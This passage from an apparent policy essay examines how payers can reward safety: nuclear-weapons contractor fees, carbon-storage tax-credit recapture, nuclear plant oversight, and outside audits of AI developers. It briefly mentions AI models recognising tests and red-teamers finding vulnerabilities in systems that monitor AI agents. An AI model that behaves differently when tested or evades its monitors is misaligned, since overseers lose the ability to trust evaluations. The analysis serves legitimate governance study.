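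The record at Los Alamos is no better. NNSA (2005) announced a major fee reduction for the University of California, which then ran the laboratory, because of safety and security failures. The waste drum burst nine years later under a different contractor, LANS. *NNSA Highly Critical of LANS in FY 2014 Performance Review* (Nartker and Jacobson, 2015) quotes NNSA's judgment that the year's shortcomings "reflect a negative trend in leadership performance".

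These repeated failures do not prove that fee cuts are useless, since the sites might have done worse without them. Serious failures are rare and there are only a few weapons sites, so comparing records before and after a fee cut provides little evidence of its effect. The inspector general's reports on Y-12 examined the break-in, the tests and the equipment, but did not estimate what the fee cuts achieved. An older GAO review of the rules for awarding fees found that NNSA did not allow award fees for unsatisfactory work, while DOE's Office of Science used a scoring system that could pay up to 84 percent of the fee to a contractor that had not met expectations.

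### Announced tests

In the same evaluation that graded Y-12's security "Unsatisfactory", NNSA wrote that the guards had shown a "highly effective" ability in that year's exercises to fight the attackers in its planning scenario. Both findings could be true, because guards who know an exercise is under way are already looking for attackers, and the main failure on 28 July was that the guards were not looking.

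Announced tests therefore mostly measure preparation for the test, even without a leak. (AI models that recognise tests create the same problem.) Some warning is unavoidable because guards carry real weapons and someone on site has to keep the exercise safe. By 2001 Wackenhut had partly solved this by recording where every guard was at a given moment and starting the exercise from those positions, so that managers could not bring in extra guards. After the 2012 leak, inspectors began using emails that recipients could not forward, and in at least one case they checked the questions with site staff in person.

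### Taking back money that the payer still holds

NNSA cut fees faster than most agencies recover money. It decided B&W Y-12's loss within six months of the break-in and LANS's within about 11 months of the accident, while FERC took about five years to order repayment from American Efficient. NNSA could act faster because it decides on the fee after the year's work is done. Its *Award Fee Plan* (2011) for a guard contractor in Nevada, for example, allows 60 days after the end of the period. NNSA can withhold the money without finding the contractor's assets or winning a lawsuit, whereas a tax authority recapturing a credit has already given it out.

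A fee cut can follow a failure quickly only if the failure comes to light in time. NNSA cut the 2014 fee for LANS, the contractor at Los Alamos, but did not reduce the \$51.9 million fee for 2013. It did cancel a contract extension that LANS had already earned. A payer could hold back part of each year's fee for longer, so that it could still cut the fee if a failure was discovered later. If NNSA had withheld 20 percent of a \$35.9 million annual fee for five years, it would have held \$7.2 million from each year and, after five years, the equivalent of a full year's fee. The contractor would probably ask for a higher fee in return for the wait.

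## The carbon-storage tax credit and how it is taken back

The US government also rewards companies for storing carbon dioxide underground, through a tax credit enacted in 2008 as section 45Q of the tax code. A company earns a fixed sum for each tonne it captures and stores, whatever the work cost. Unlike with the weapons-site fees, the government has to claim the money back if the gas escapes.

### A payment per tonne

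The credit is worth \$85 for a tonne captured at a factory or power plant and stored underground, and \$180 for a tonne drawn directly from the air. Companies that reused the gas, or injected it into old oil fields to push out more oil, used to earn only \$60 and \$130. According to the Payne Institute's *Keeping Up with Carbon*, a law of July 2025 raised those uses to the storage rates. The rates will rise with inflation from 2027. PolicyRisk gives the statute's basic amounts as \$17 and \$36, and projects generally earn five times as much by meeting rules on wages and apprentices. A company can claim the credit for 12 years after its capture equipment starts work.

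Nobody can weigh gas that lies deep underground, so the site's operator calculates the amount stored as

$$S = I - P - L$$

where $I$ is the gas injected, $P$ the gas that comes back up with oil and $L$ the gas that leaks. Operators of ordinary storage sites need a monitoring plan approved by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and they report their figures to the agency. Oil producers may follow an international standard instead. An independent engineer or geologist must then certify their figures every year, under penalty of perjury. The company picks the engineer, as Gujarat's factories picked their auditors.

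Some of the rules guard against gaming. A company generally can't claim the credit for gas from natural underground deposits of nearly pure carbon dioxide, and moving stored gas from one oil project to another counts as removing it from storage. Otherwise a company could collect \$85 each time it moved gas from one underground site to another. But the credit makes no deduction for gas that companies would have injected anyway. Oil companies were injecting carbon dioxide long before the credit existed, and some would presumably have continued without it.

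The monitoring system may also be at risk. In December 2025 the IRS (2025) gave companies another way to prove that year's storage in case the EPA did not open its reporting system. JD Supra's *Treasury Establishes 45Q Carbon Capture Tax Credit Safe Harbor* describes the concern that companies would no longer be able to rely on the EPA's standard.

### Credits claimed without a plan

Companies claimed most of the early credits without the required monitoring plan. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (2020), which oversees the IRS, reported that 672 taxpayers had claimed over \$1 billion for the years 2010 to 2019. Ten of them claimed 99.9 percent of the money, including about \$894 million, or 87 percent of the total, while they had no approved plan.

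The claims without a plan involved 25 tax filings. The IRS had examined 17 of them and refused the whole credit in 14, worth about \$531 million. It had not refused the remaining \$363 million or so, though some audits were still open. Four years later, Taxpayers for Common Sense's *TCS Letter to IRS on 45Q* (2024) noted that the government had published no further update.

The IRS could easily have checked for an approved plan, because the EPA posts every one on its website, but the IRS's instructions to its examiners did not suggest that they coordinate with the EPA. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Five Fast Facts about Oversight of the 45Q Tax Credit* (2024) calls the claims fraudulent, which goes further than the inspector general did. The companies may have stored every tonne they claimed, but the government was accepting their claims without verifying them.

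### How recapture works

The IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2021) sets out the rules for taking back the credit, known as recapture. A leak occurs when stored gas reaches the atmosphere. The company, the site's operator or a regulator may discover it. The company or its storage contractor must then calculate how many tonnes escaped, and the IRS verifies the figure.

The company subtracts the leaked tonnes from the tonnes it stored that year. If it stored more than it lost, it receives a smaller credit. If it lost more than it stored, it receives no credit for the year and must repay credits for the excess. The IRS treats the excess as coming from the previous year's storage, then from the year before that, going back at most three years. It uses this order even if the escaped gas was the first stored. The company repays each year's credits at that year's rate, as extra tax, and the formula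 adds no interest.

Suppose a company stores 1 million tonnes a year for five years and claims \$85 million each year. In the sixth year it stores 400,000 tonnes and then discovers a leak.

| Leak discovered | Credit for year 6 | Repaid | Kept for leaked gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 tonnes | \$8.5 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 million tonnes | Nothing | \$136 million | Nothing |
| 4.2 million tonnes | Nothing | \$255 million | \$68 million |

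In the middle case, the excess is 1.6 million tonnes, so the company loses all of its year-5 credit and 60 percent of its year-4 credit. In the last case, the excess is 3.8 million tonnes, but only the credit for the 3 million tonnes stored in years 3 to 5 can be recaptured. In one of the regulations' examples, 6.2 million tonnes leak, and 3.2 million of them are beyond recapture.

Many companies owe too little tax to use the whole credit, so the law lets them sell it. According to CustomsMobile's *Special rules*, which reproduces the regulation, the buyer owes any recapture in proportion to the share it bought. If a bank that had no part in running the site had bought the whole year-5 credit and half of the year-4 credit, it would owe \$110.5 million after the leak of 2 million tonnes, and the storage company would owe \$25.5 million. Cleary Gottlieb's *Final Regulations Under Section 6418*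 reports that taxpayers asked Treasury to leave this risk with the seller of investment credits, and that Treasury refused.

The rule gives buyers a reason to inspect the site or demand a lower price. They also have a reason to check the paperwork, because a buyer who claims more credit than the project earned owes the excess plus 20 percent, unless it can show reasonable cause, such as reliance on an expert's report. If the ten large claimants had sold their credits under this rule, their buyers would probably have looked for the missing EPA plans.

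### Three years

Treasury first proposed a five-year look-back period. Companies asked for three years or one, partly because a shorter period would make projects cheaper to finance, while another commenter wanted 99 years. Treasury chose three, reasoning that gas is most likely to escape soon after injection. Supporters of a short period cited a 2005 international scientific report, which found that well-chosen, well-managed reservoirs would very likely keep more than 99 percent of their gas for 100 years. That finding does not cover badly chosen or badly managed sites, where recapture matters most.

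The recapture period ends three years after the company last claims the credit, or earlier if monitoring ends. While a company is still storing gas, a leak reduces its credit for that year even if the leaked gas was stored long ago, so the limit on recapture mainly protects companies whose sites have slowed down or closed.

Ordinary investment credits, which reward a company for building something such as a solar plant, work differently from the carbon-storage credit. According to PolicyRisk's *Other Special Rules*, the company repays the whole credit if the property stops qualifying in the first year, 80 percent in the second, and 20 percentage points less each year after that, with nothing due after the fifth. A company that received \$10 million and sold the plant in the third year would repay \$6 million.

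The sliding scale makes sense for a solar plant because taxpayers have already received some clean power. Storing carbon dioxide for three years does the climate little good if the gas then escapes, so taking back the full sum is reasonable. Some AI safeguards resemble the solar plant and others resemble carbon storage. A filter that blocked harmful requests for three years protected people during that time, but once a thief has copied a model's weights, the earlier years of security are worth much less.

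### Why money is hard to take back

A leak in the fourth year after the last claim costs the company nothing under these rules. A longer period would catch more failures, but it would also give the company more time to run out of money, as American Efficient did.

A company that cannot repay also has less reason to prevent a failure. Suppose better monitoring costs \$1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of the \$136 million recapture from 2 percent to 1 percent. The monitoring saves a rich company an average of \$1.36 million a year, so the company buys it. A company with only \$20 million to lose doesn't buy it, because it would save an average of only \$200,000 a year. A rich company can put itself in the same position by owning the site through a subsidiary with few assets.

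The company and the IRS may also disagree about what caused a loss. The rules excuse losses unrelated to how the company chose, ran or maintained the site, such as those caused by volcanic activity or terrorist attacks. Companies asked Treasury to add earthquakes, hurricanes, pandemics and government actions to its examples, but it did not expand the list. After an earthquake, the company would blame nature, and the IRS might blame the choice of site. Dropping the exceptions would end these disputes but make companies pay for bad luck, and they would want a higher credit in return. Disputes over AI could be harder to settle, because a break-in might involve the developer's safeguard, a customer's stolen password and a flaw in someone else's software.

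Recapture also gives a company a reason to hide a failure, as injury bonuses do. Treasury refused to let companies cancel a recapture by storing extra gas after they had stopped claiming credits, because this would have made leaks much less costly. The refusal gives companies more reason to prevent leaks, but also more reason not to report them.

### Paying later, or making someone else promise

The simplest alternative is to pay in instalments. Instead of paying an AI developer \$10 million when its filter passes a test, a government could pay \$2.5 million at the end of each of four years in which the filter passes again. As with metered energy savings, the payments would stop after a failure, but the developer has to wait for its money. If it discounts future payments at 10 percent a year, the four payments are worth about \$7.9 million to it today, and the government would have to raise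 each one to about \$3.15 million to match the original \$10 million. Holding back part of each payment, as with contractors' fees, is a compromise between paying up front and paying in instalments.

A bond lets the developer receive the money at once. For a fee, a bank or insurer promises to repay the government if the developer cannot. This protects the government if the developer goes bankrupt, but it does not settle disputes or reveal hidden failures, because the guarantor has as much reason as the developer to deny that anything went wrong.

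Treasury has pointed out that companies can buy insurance against recapture of the carbon credit. Insurance gives careless companies a reason to improve if the insurer charges them more, but it removes much of the reason to be careful if everybody is charged the same. Insurers would find it hard to set the right price for AI insurance because they have few past losses to go on.

Companies can also insure one another through a shared reserve. California lets polluters cover some of their emissions with credits from forest owners whose trees store carbon. Each forest project puts some of its credits into a reserve, and when a fire destroys a forest, the state cancels credits from the reserve to make up for the lost carbon. The reserve is supposed to cover losses for 100 years, but Grayson Badgley and colleagues estimated in 2022 that wildfires had used up nearly a fifth of it in less than ten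 years. That was at least 95 percent of the credits that projects had contributed to cover fire for the full 100 years.

The reserve did cover those losses, which a bankrupt forest owner could not have done. But its contributions were too small, and a dry year raises the danger in many forests at once. A reserve for AI developers would be even more vulnerable to simultaneous losses, because there are few developers and a new method of attack might defeat all their filters in the same month. Their contributions would have to be large enough to cover a year in which most of them failed.

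### A deposit from AI companies

Bornstein and Bedi (2026) suggest in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that AI companies pay a deposit and get it back with interest after a set period if their model has not caused any safety issues. The paper is mainly about making AI use less computing power, and it covers the deposit in one sentence, without specifying the amount, the period, or who would judge safety. They took the idea from deposits on drinks bottles, which led people in Michigan to return 95 percent of their bottles after a year.

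The deposit solves the bankruptcy problem, up to the amount deposited, because the government already has the money. It does little about the other problems. A shop refunds a bottle deposit when the customer returns the bottle, but an AI company would have to show that something had not happened. A harm that appeared after the refund would cost the company nothing, and a company that discovered one earlier would lose its deposit by reporting it. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a safety issue and whether the model caused it. If any issue forfeits the whole deposit, a company that loses it over a minor fault in the second month has no deposit left to lose if a more serious issue follows.

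The deposit would also have to be very large. In the race between two developers, moving to the safer level cut a developer's own chance of causing a disaster from 20 to 10 percent, and the government had to close a gap of \$200 million. Closing that gap would take a \$2 billion deposit, which a careless developer would still get back 80 percent of the time. If the chance fell from 2 to 1 percent instead, the deposit would have to be \$20 billion. Small companies could not pay the deposit at all, and a developer that could earn 15 percent on its money but received 4 percent from the government would lose \$220 million a year on a \$2 billion deposit, however careful it was.

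A better version would return part of the deposit each year after outside assessors retested the safeguards, so that the refund depended on evidence of safety rather than on the absence of bad news. Bornstein and Bedi also mention that the company might receive a loan instead of paying a deposit, but don't explain what would happen to the loan after a failure. If the government demanded early repayment, it would again be trying to recover money the company might already have spent.

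## Paying on warning signs at nuclear power plants

If the government returns a company's deposit after a few years without a disaster, most careless companies will get their deposits back too, because disasters are rare. American nuclear power plants present the same problem, since the last meltdown at one of them was in 1979. Since then, the industry, its insurer and its regulator have looked for warning signs that happen often enough to count.

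### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company has the same chance $p$ of causing a disaster every year. Its chance of getting through $n$ years without one is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians put an upper limit on $p$ by asking how large it could be before such a run became a 1-in-20 stroke of luck:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean years, the upper limit on the risk is 1 percent a year, and proving a risk below 1 in 10,000 a year takes about 30,000 clean years. All 95 American reactors together would need more than three centuries to collect that many, and the result would apply only to the average reactor. The approximation fails for short records. The exact formula gives a limit of 45 percent a year after five clean years, so a record that short rules out almost nothing.

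If a government offered AI developers \$100 million for five clean years, a developer with a yearly risk of 1 percent would have a 95.1 percent chance of collecting, and one with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent would have a 99.5 percent chance. Being ten times safer would therefore raise a developer's expected payment by only about \$4.4 million.

Paying on warning signs, which are more common than disasters, gives developers a much stronger incentive to be careful. Suppose a careless developer has a serious warning sign in 30 percent of years and a careful one in 10 percent. The careless developer has a 17 percent chance of going five years without one, and the careful developer has a 59 percent chance. The same \$100 million payment is therefore worth about \$42 million more, on average, to the careful developer. This works only if the warning signs precede disasters and the developer can't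 hide them.

### Grades from other plants' engineers

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the companies that owned nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect them. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each site every two years. Roughly a third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one visit. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more on the report. It also watches how the plant's operators perform in a simulator.

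INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5, which leads to a shutdown. When the commission reported, about 40 percent of sites had a 1, 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year, at a private meeting, INPO's president tells the companies' chief executives every site's grade, and any executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it there. INPO does not publish the grades.

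The grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance. According to the commission, staff of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by its customers, may look at the grades at INPO's office at least once a year but get no copies, and NEIL charges top-rated sites lower premiums. The commission does not give the size of the discount, but one plant's policy suggests that it can't matter very much. *Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Hyde, 2007), a submission to the federal regulator, includes the policies of the South Texas Project, which has two reactors. The main policy cost \$1,963,000 for a year and covered \$500 million of damage. A 20 percent discount would have saved about \$393,000. The two reactors can produce about 2,500 megawatts, so at \$40 per megawatt-hour they earn that much in roughly four hours.

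The policy gives the insurer stronger ways to influence a plant. The insurer can ask the plant to take a dangerous machine out of service and, if the plant refuses, suspend cover for any resulting accident. The policy also ends automatically if INPO suspends the plant's membership and the plant doesn't tell the insurer within five business days. The plant would struggle to find another insurer, because NEIL covers essentially all American nuclear utility property, according to the ratings agency AM Best (Captive International, *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed*, 2024).

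The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is an example of INPO's influence. Starting in December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees sleeping on the job. The regulator ordered the plant to shut down, and an INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the first reports.

Critics have asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. INPO has less reason to be lenient than the Gujarat auditors had, because every company contributes according to the number of reactors it owns and no plant can take its business elsewhere. But INPO has a reason to keep bad news private, because all of its members would suffer if the public lost confidence in nuclear power. The commission credits INPO with part of the industry's improvement since the 1980s, including far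 fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO's effect is hard to isolate, because there were no plants outside it to compare with and the regulator was changing its own methods over the same period.

### The regulator's ratings

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, publishes its ratings of plants. Since 2000 its Reactor Oversight Process has combined inspectors' findings with performance indicators that plants report themselves, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. NRC colours each result green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern, and inspects a plant more closely as its results get worse. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group that often criticises NRC, describes the agency's handling of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona as the system at its best. NRC kept raising its level of concern there until the owner reversed the plant's decline.

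Nuclear Engineering International reports that NRC placed 90 of the 95 reactors in its highest category for 2025 and the other five in the second. Paying for the highest category would reward about 95 percent of reactors, while INPO gave its best grade to about 40 percent of sites. The difference may arise partly because NRC looks for plants that need more supervision and INPO looks for excellence.

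GAO's *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (2006) reviewed the system's first years and reported that nearly all inspection findings were of low safety significance and that only five plants had received the highest level of oversight. GAO also found that NRC had been slow to improve at spotting early signs of decline, an ability a payer would rely on.

Paying on the indicators could make them less reliable. An operator with a bonus for few unplanned shutdowns would have a reason to keep a reactor running when its safety was in doubt. Unlike a worker hiding a sprained wrist to keep the injury count low, the operator would be making an accident more likely as well as distorting the record.

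### How close each mishap came

NRC also estimates how close each mishap came to damaging a reactor's core, using a method described in its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020). Plants must by law report certain events, and reviewers discard about 85 percent of the reports as unimportant. Analysts study the rest, often with a computer model of the plant that estimates how likely different combinations of failures are to end in core damage. If equipment was broken, they calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage while it was out of order. If the reactor shut down or lost power, they calculate how likely core damage was, given everything else that had failed. NRC generally calls an event a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

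Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 25 years and has two backup diesel generators, each of which fails to start 1 time in 50. If it has no power at all, it damages its core 1 time in 20. One generator breaks, and nobody notices for three months. The chance of core damage during those months is

$$0.04 \times 0.25 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.00001$$

or 1 in 100,000. With both generators working, it would have been 1 in 5 million. The outside power stayed on, so nothing happened, and a bonus for a clean record would have paid the plant in full. Under NRC's method the plant has a precursor ten times above the threshold.

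*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) reports that the NRC identified 74 precursors in the decade to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began, though the rate showed no significant trend over that decade. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. A payer that counted precursors would therefore treat a broken fan controller much like an event hundreds of times more dangerous. If it added up the probabilities instead, one bad storm could determine a plant's payments for a decade.

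The count is also a poor guide to a single plant's safety. With 74 precursors among roughly 95 reactors, a typical reactor has one about every 13 years. The South Texas plant had only one precursor before 2024, in 1993, and then had three in 2024. A bonus for having none would have paid the plant for thirty years and then stopped, but neither the payments nor their end would have been good evidence of how well it was run. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) points out that NRC designed the programme to measure the risk from all plants together. A government could use the programme to judge whether an industry is getting safer, but not to decide which company deserves a payment this year.

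### Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles in the lid and eaten away the steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspection team found that the plant had a programme for detecting this kind of corrosion but had not carried it out effectively for years.

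The reactor stayed shut for two years. NRC later put the chance of core damage at 6 in 1,000, counting several other weaknesses that inspectors found at the plant, including a drain that debris might have blocked in an emergency. NRC's list of precursors gives the same figure for a fault at the Shearon Harris plant in 1991 and a higher one, 1 in 100, for an accident at Davis-Besse itself in 1985. That doesn't support the Union of Concerned Scientists' statement that, by NRC's estimate, no American reactor incident since Three Mile Island had come closer to a meltdown.

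NRC had not seen the danger coming. In April 2002, a month after the discovery, it held a public meeting near the plant to present its assessment of the previous year, which rated Davis-Besse among the top performers, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that NRC had regarded the owner as a good performer and had therefore inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. NRC had also let the plant postpone a shutdown during which it would have looked for cracked nozzles. NRC (2004) replied that GAO's draft was unbalanced, but agreed that its own oversight should have caught the problem. INPO's grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether its inspectors did any better. INPO's confidential report on the incident was leaked to the press in November 2002 (Ideastream Public Media, 2002).

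The plant's good rating thus led to fewer of the inspections that might have shown the rating was wrong. A low injury rate had the same effect at Texas City. A payer can avoid this by setting the number of tests regardless of past results and choosing some of them at random.

There were warning signs, but NRC didn't rate them. The plant's air coolers had needed no cleaning for several years, but in 1999 staff had to clean boric acid off them nine times. Staff noticed a reddish-brown colour, but the owner, FirstEnergy, thought the coolers themselves were rusting. It later told Nuclear Engineering International that staff had recognised all the problems but "no collective significance was recognised". Officials at Y-12 had made the same mistake with their lists of broken equipment. In slides on the root cause, Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station blamed a focus on production combined with doing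 the minimum to comply with the rules. Indicators with a fixed pass mark are badly suited to catching that attitude, because a company that does the minimum passes.

The NRC's list of significant precursors might have given a hint about Davis-Besse. Six of the 31 events it lists from late November 1977 onward happened there, and no other plant site has more than three. That would have been extremely unlikely if the events had fallen on reactors at random. But five of the six date from before 1986, several from the plant's first years of operation, when reactors tend to have more trouble. A payer in 2001 would have needed a good reason to count them against the plant.

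The NRC made 51 recommendations for improving its oversight after the incident at Davis-Besse. In May 2026 it announced that the plant had operated safely in 2025 (NRC 2026). That may well be right, but the plant's ratings also looked good in 2001.

### Checking a warning sign against accidents that hardly happen

Researchers can check injury reports against clinic records, but there have been almost no meltdowns against which to check warning signs at nuclear plants. They can still test a warning sign in three indirect ways, each with a limitation.

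The easiest check is to test the parts. If 190 backup generators are each tested once a month and fail 1 time in 50, the industry sees about 46 failures a year, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 15 percent. A model can then combine many such rates to estimate the chance of an accident that nobody has seen. Its weakness is that it multiplies the rates as if failures were unrelated, which gives a 1 in 2,500 chance that both of a plant's generators fail. If a batch of bad fuel would stop both 1 time in 500, losing both is about six times as likely as that. The model also leaves out any sequence of failures that nobody has thought of.

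I also compared the model's total with what happened. The core damage probabilities that NRC gives for the 30 significant precursors from December 1977 to 2002 add up to about 0.48. NRC leaves the Three Mile Island accident off the list because the core was damaged. The model therefore implies about half a meltdown from events this serious, and the country had one. The agreement is reassuring but proves little, since a single accident is statistically compatible with any expected number from about 0.03 to 5.6. One event, a 1978 instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant in California, also accounts for 0.3 of the total.

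Three Mile Island's second reactor also appears on the list, for an event in April 1978, eleven months before its meltdown. It was one of seven plants with a significant precursor that year. About 70 American reactors were running, so it would have been among the seven by luck about one time in ten. The analysts also knew about the meltdown when they scored the 1978 event. According to the National Academy of Engineering, the programme started only in the summer of 1979, and its first major report, covering 1969 to 1979, came out in 1982.

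The most useful check for a payer would be whether plants with poor indicators go on to have more precursors, which are far more common than meltdowns. Statistical studies of this are hard to find. GAO's reviews examined how NRC ran its oversight, and Davis-Besse is one case in which the indicators missed a serious problem, but neither shows how often the indicators are right.

Ten years of records would only just be enough for a study to show even a doubling of risk at reactors with low ratings. If five reactors a year fall below the top category and the category is unrelated to risk, those reactors would have about four precursors in ten years. If a low rating doubles the risk, they would have about eight. When four are expected, eight or more would occur by chance about one time in 20.

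The researcher would also have to avoid counting the same inspection finding twice. Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 came from findings of white or worse, which can also lower a plant's rating. Comparing ratings and precursors from the same year would therefore make the ratings appear to work even if they predicted nothing. A fair test would use one year's rating to predict precursors over the next few years. It would also look separately at the precursors that NRC's analysts found without an inspection finding, which make up about half of the decade's total.

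The NRC is best placed to do this, but it has recently been reviewing its reactor oversight system less. According to Aird's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, NRC staff asked to suspend some self-assessments for 2024 and 2025, including the annual report on them to the agency's commissioners, because a 2024 law on nuclear power required similar work.

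## What outside assessors can verify about AI developers

The organisations that assess AI developers are mostly small, depend on the developers for access, and are new to the work, whereas nuclear inspectors have had decades to learn which tests of a plant are informative. AI assessors already examine, in some form, five results that a government might pay for: the security of the files that contain a model, safeguards that withstand attack, the absence of a dangerous capability, the model's behaviour, and the developer's record of incidents. Developers took part in the assessments described here voluntarily, and there is no sign that a payment depended on any of them. The assessments therefore provide evidence of how well assessors can measure these results, but little evidence of how developers would behave if money were at stake.

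### How much an auditor takes on trust

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The model's answers, with filters on and off, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, hidden models | \$300,000 to \$600,000 |
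| AAL-2 | Months | Also test logs, incident records and staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample, skilled fraud | \$1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years | Everything, including the model's weights and training data | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records and sites inspected at short notice | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

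At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would notice a glaring failure but mostly accept the developer's claims. At AAL-2, the auditor could rerun some of the developer's tests and confirm that the developer followed its release procedure, which would expose carelessness or cherry-picked results. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer has to pay the auditor. An AAL-4 audit would have to convince a party that expects cheating, such as a rival government under a treaty.

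In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult to achieve and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. For that review, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

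A \$1 million audit would add only half a percent to the \$200 million payment in the race model. Good assessors and real access are much scarcer than money. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to the model and to information. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

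What a payer can believe also depends on the terms on which assessors work. Early in 2026 METR studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could withdraw silently before releasing any private information for it, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also admits it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices are an understandable way to keep a voluntary project going, but a payer needs to compare companies. If assessors allowed silent exits from a paid scheme, a company that expected a bad result would leave.

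### The security of the model's weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters. In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals looking for an easy target. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 should stop their highest-priority operations.

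An assessor would compare the developer's controls with the list for the level it claims, then try to break in. This works reasonably well at the lower levels, because a payer can hire people with the skills of a criminal gang. Level 5 concerns attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, and nobody can hire them for a test, so a level 5 certificate would rest largely on judgement about the design. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) appeared only in May 2026, and it claims only that a level 5 system "could plausibly thwart" operations by such attackers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes more than 50 participants, including people from AI laboratories and chip companies, who are working on how to reach the level.

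Developers don't publish which security level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk posted by FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier laboratories had nearly finished level 2 and were moving to level 3, with a few starting on level 4. If that is about right, a payment for level 2 would mostly go to developers that would have reached it anyway, and a payment for level 5 might go unclaimed for years.

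Weight theft is itself a serious harm, so this result is closer than most to what the public cares about. But it leaves out other things worth stealing, such as algorithmic insights (knowledge of how to build a powerful model cheaply), which a later RAND report covers. These are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already had AI research stolen.

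Checking a developer's data centres, staff access and suppliers looks like at least AAL-2 work, so each check would probably cost \$1 million or more. Most of the evidence would have to stay secret, because a list of weaknesses would help thieves. The payer would see a level and have to trust whoever awarded it. Assessors also become targets. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

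### Safeguards against misuse

Testing a filter is the easiest of the five assessments. Assessors try to get forbidden help from the model, count their successes, and switch the filter off to see what it was blocking. Another team can repeat the attacks, as the back-checkers in Gujarat repeated readings. The work resembles an AAL-1 audit, which costs \$300,000 to \$600,000.

It can be hard to know what an assessment result covers. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, distinguishes the model from the system built around it, including the filters and the user interface. One model can be used in many systems with different risks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but the filters did not run on conversations with its contractors until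 April 2026. An assessor who attacked the public product during those eleven months would have correctly found that its filters worked. Brundage and colleagues use the term portfolio blindness for this kind of mistake, in which an auditor examines the most visible system and readers take it to represent the whole company.

A payment for a safety filter should depend on both the filter's strength and the share of use it covers. A filter that stops 99 percent of the attacks it screens but runs on only 90 percent of conversations would stop about 89 percent of all attacks if attackers chose their route at random, but attackers who know which route is unfiltered can avoid it entirely.

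The pass mark also needs thought, because skilled attackers usually find something. In March 2026 METR reported that one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported similar results after three weeks at OpenAI. These were defences against the companies' own models, but filters against criminals are unlikely to be much better. A payer that demanded a clean report would either pay nobody or reward assessors who did not look hard. It could instead base payment on how long a competent team needs to break the filter, or on how quickly the developer fixes the flaws the team finds.

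How much a strong filter reduces harm depends on how many people would have tried to misuse the model and whether they could use a competitor's model instead. Assessors cannot learn either by testing the filter.

### A capability that is absent

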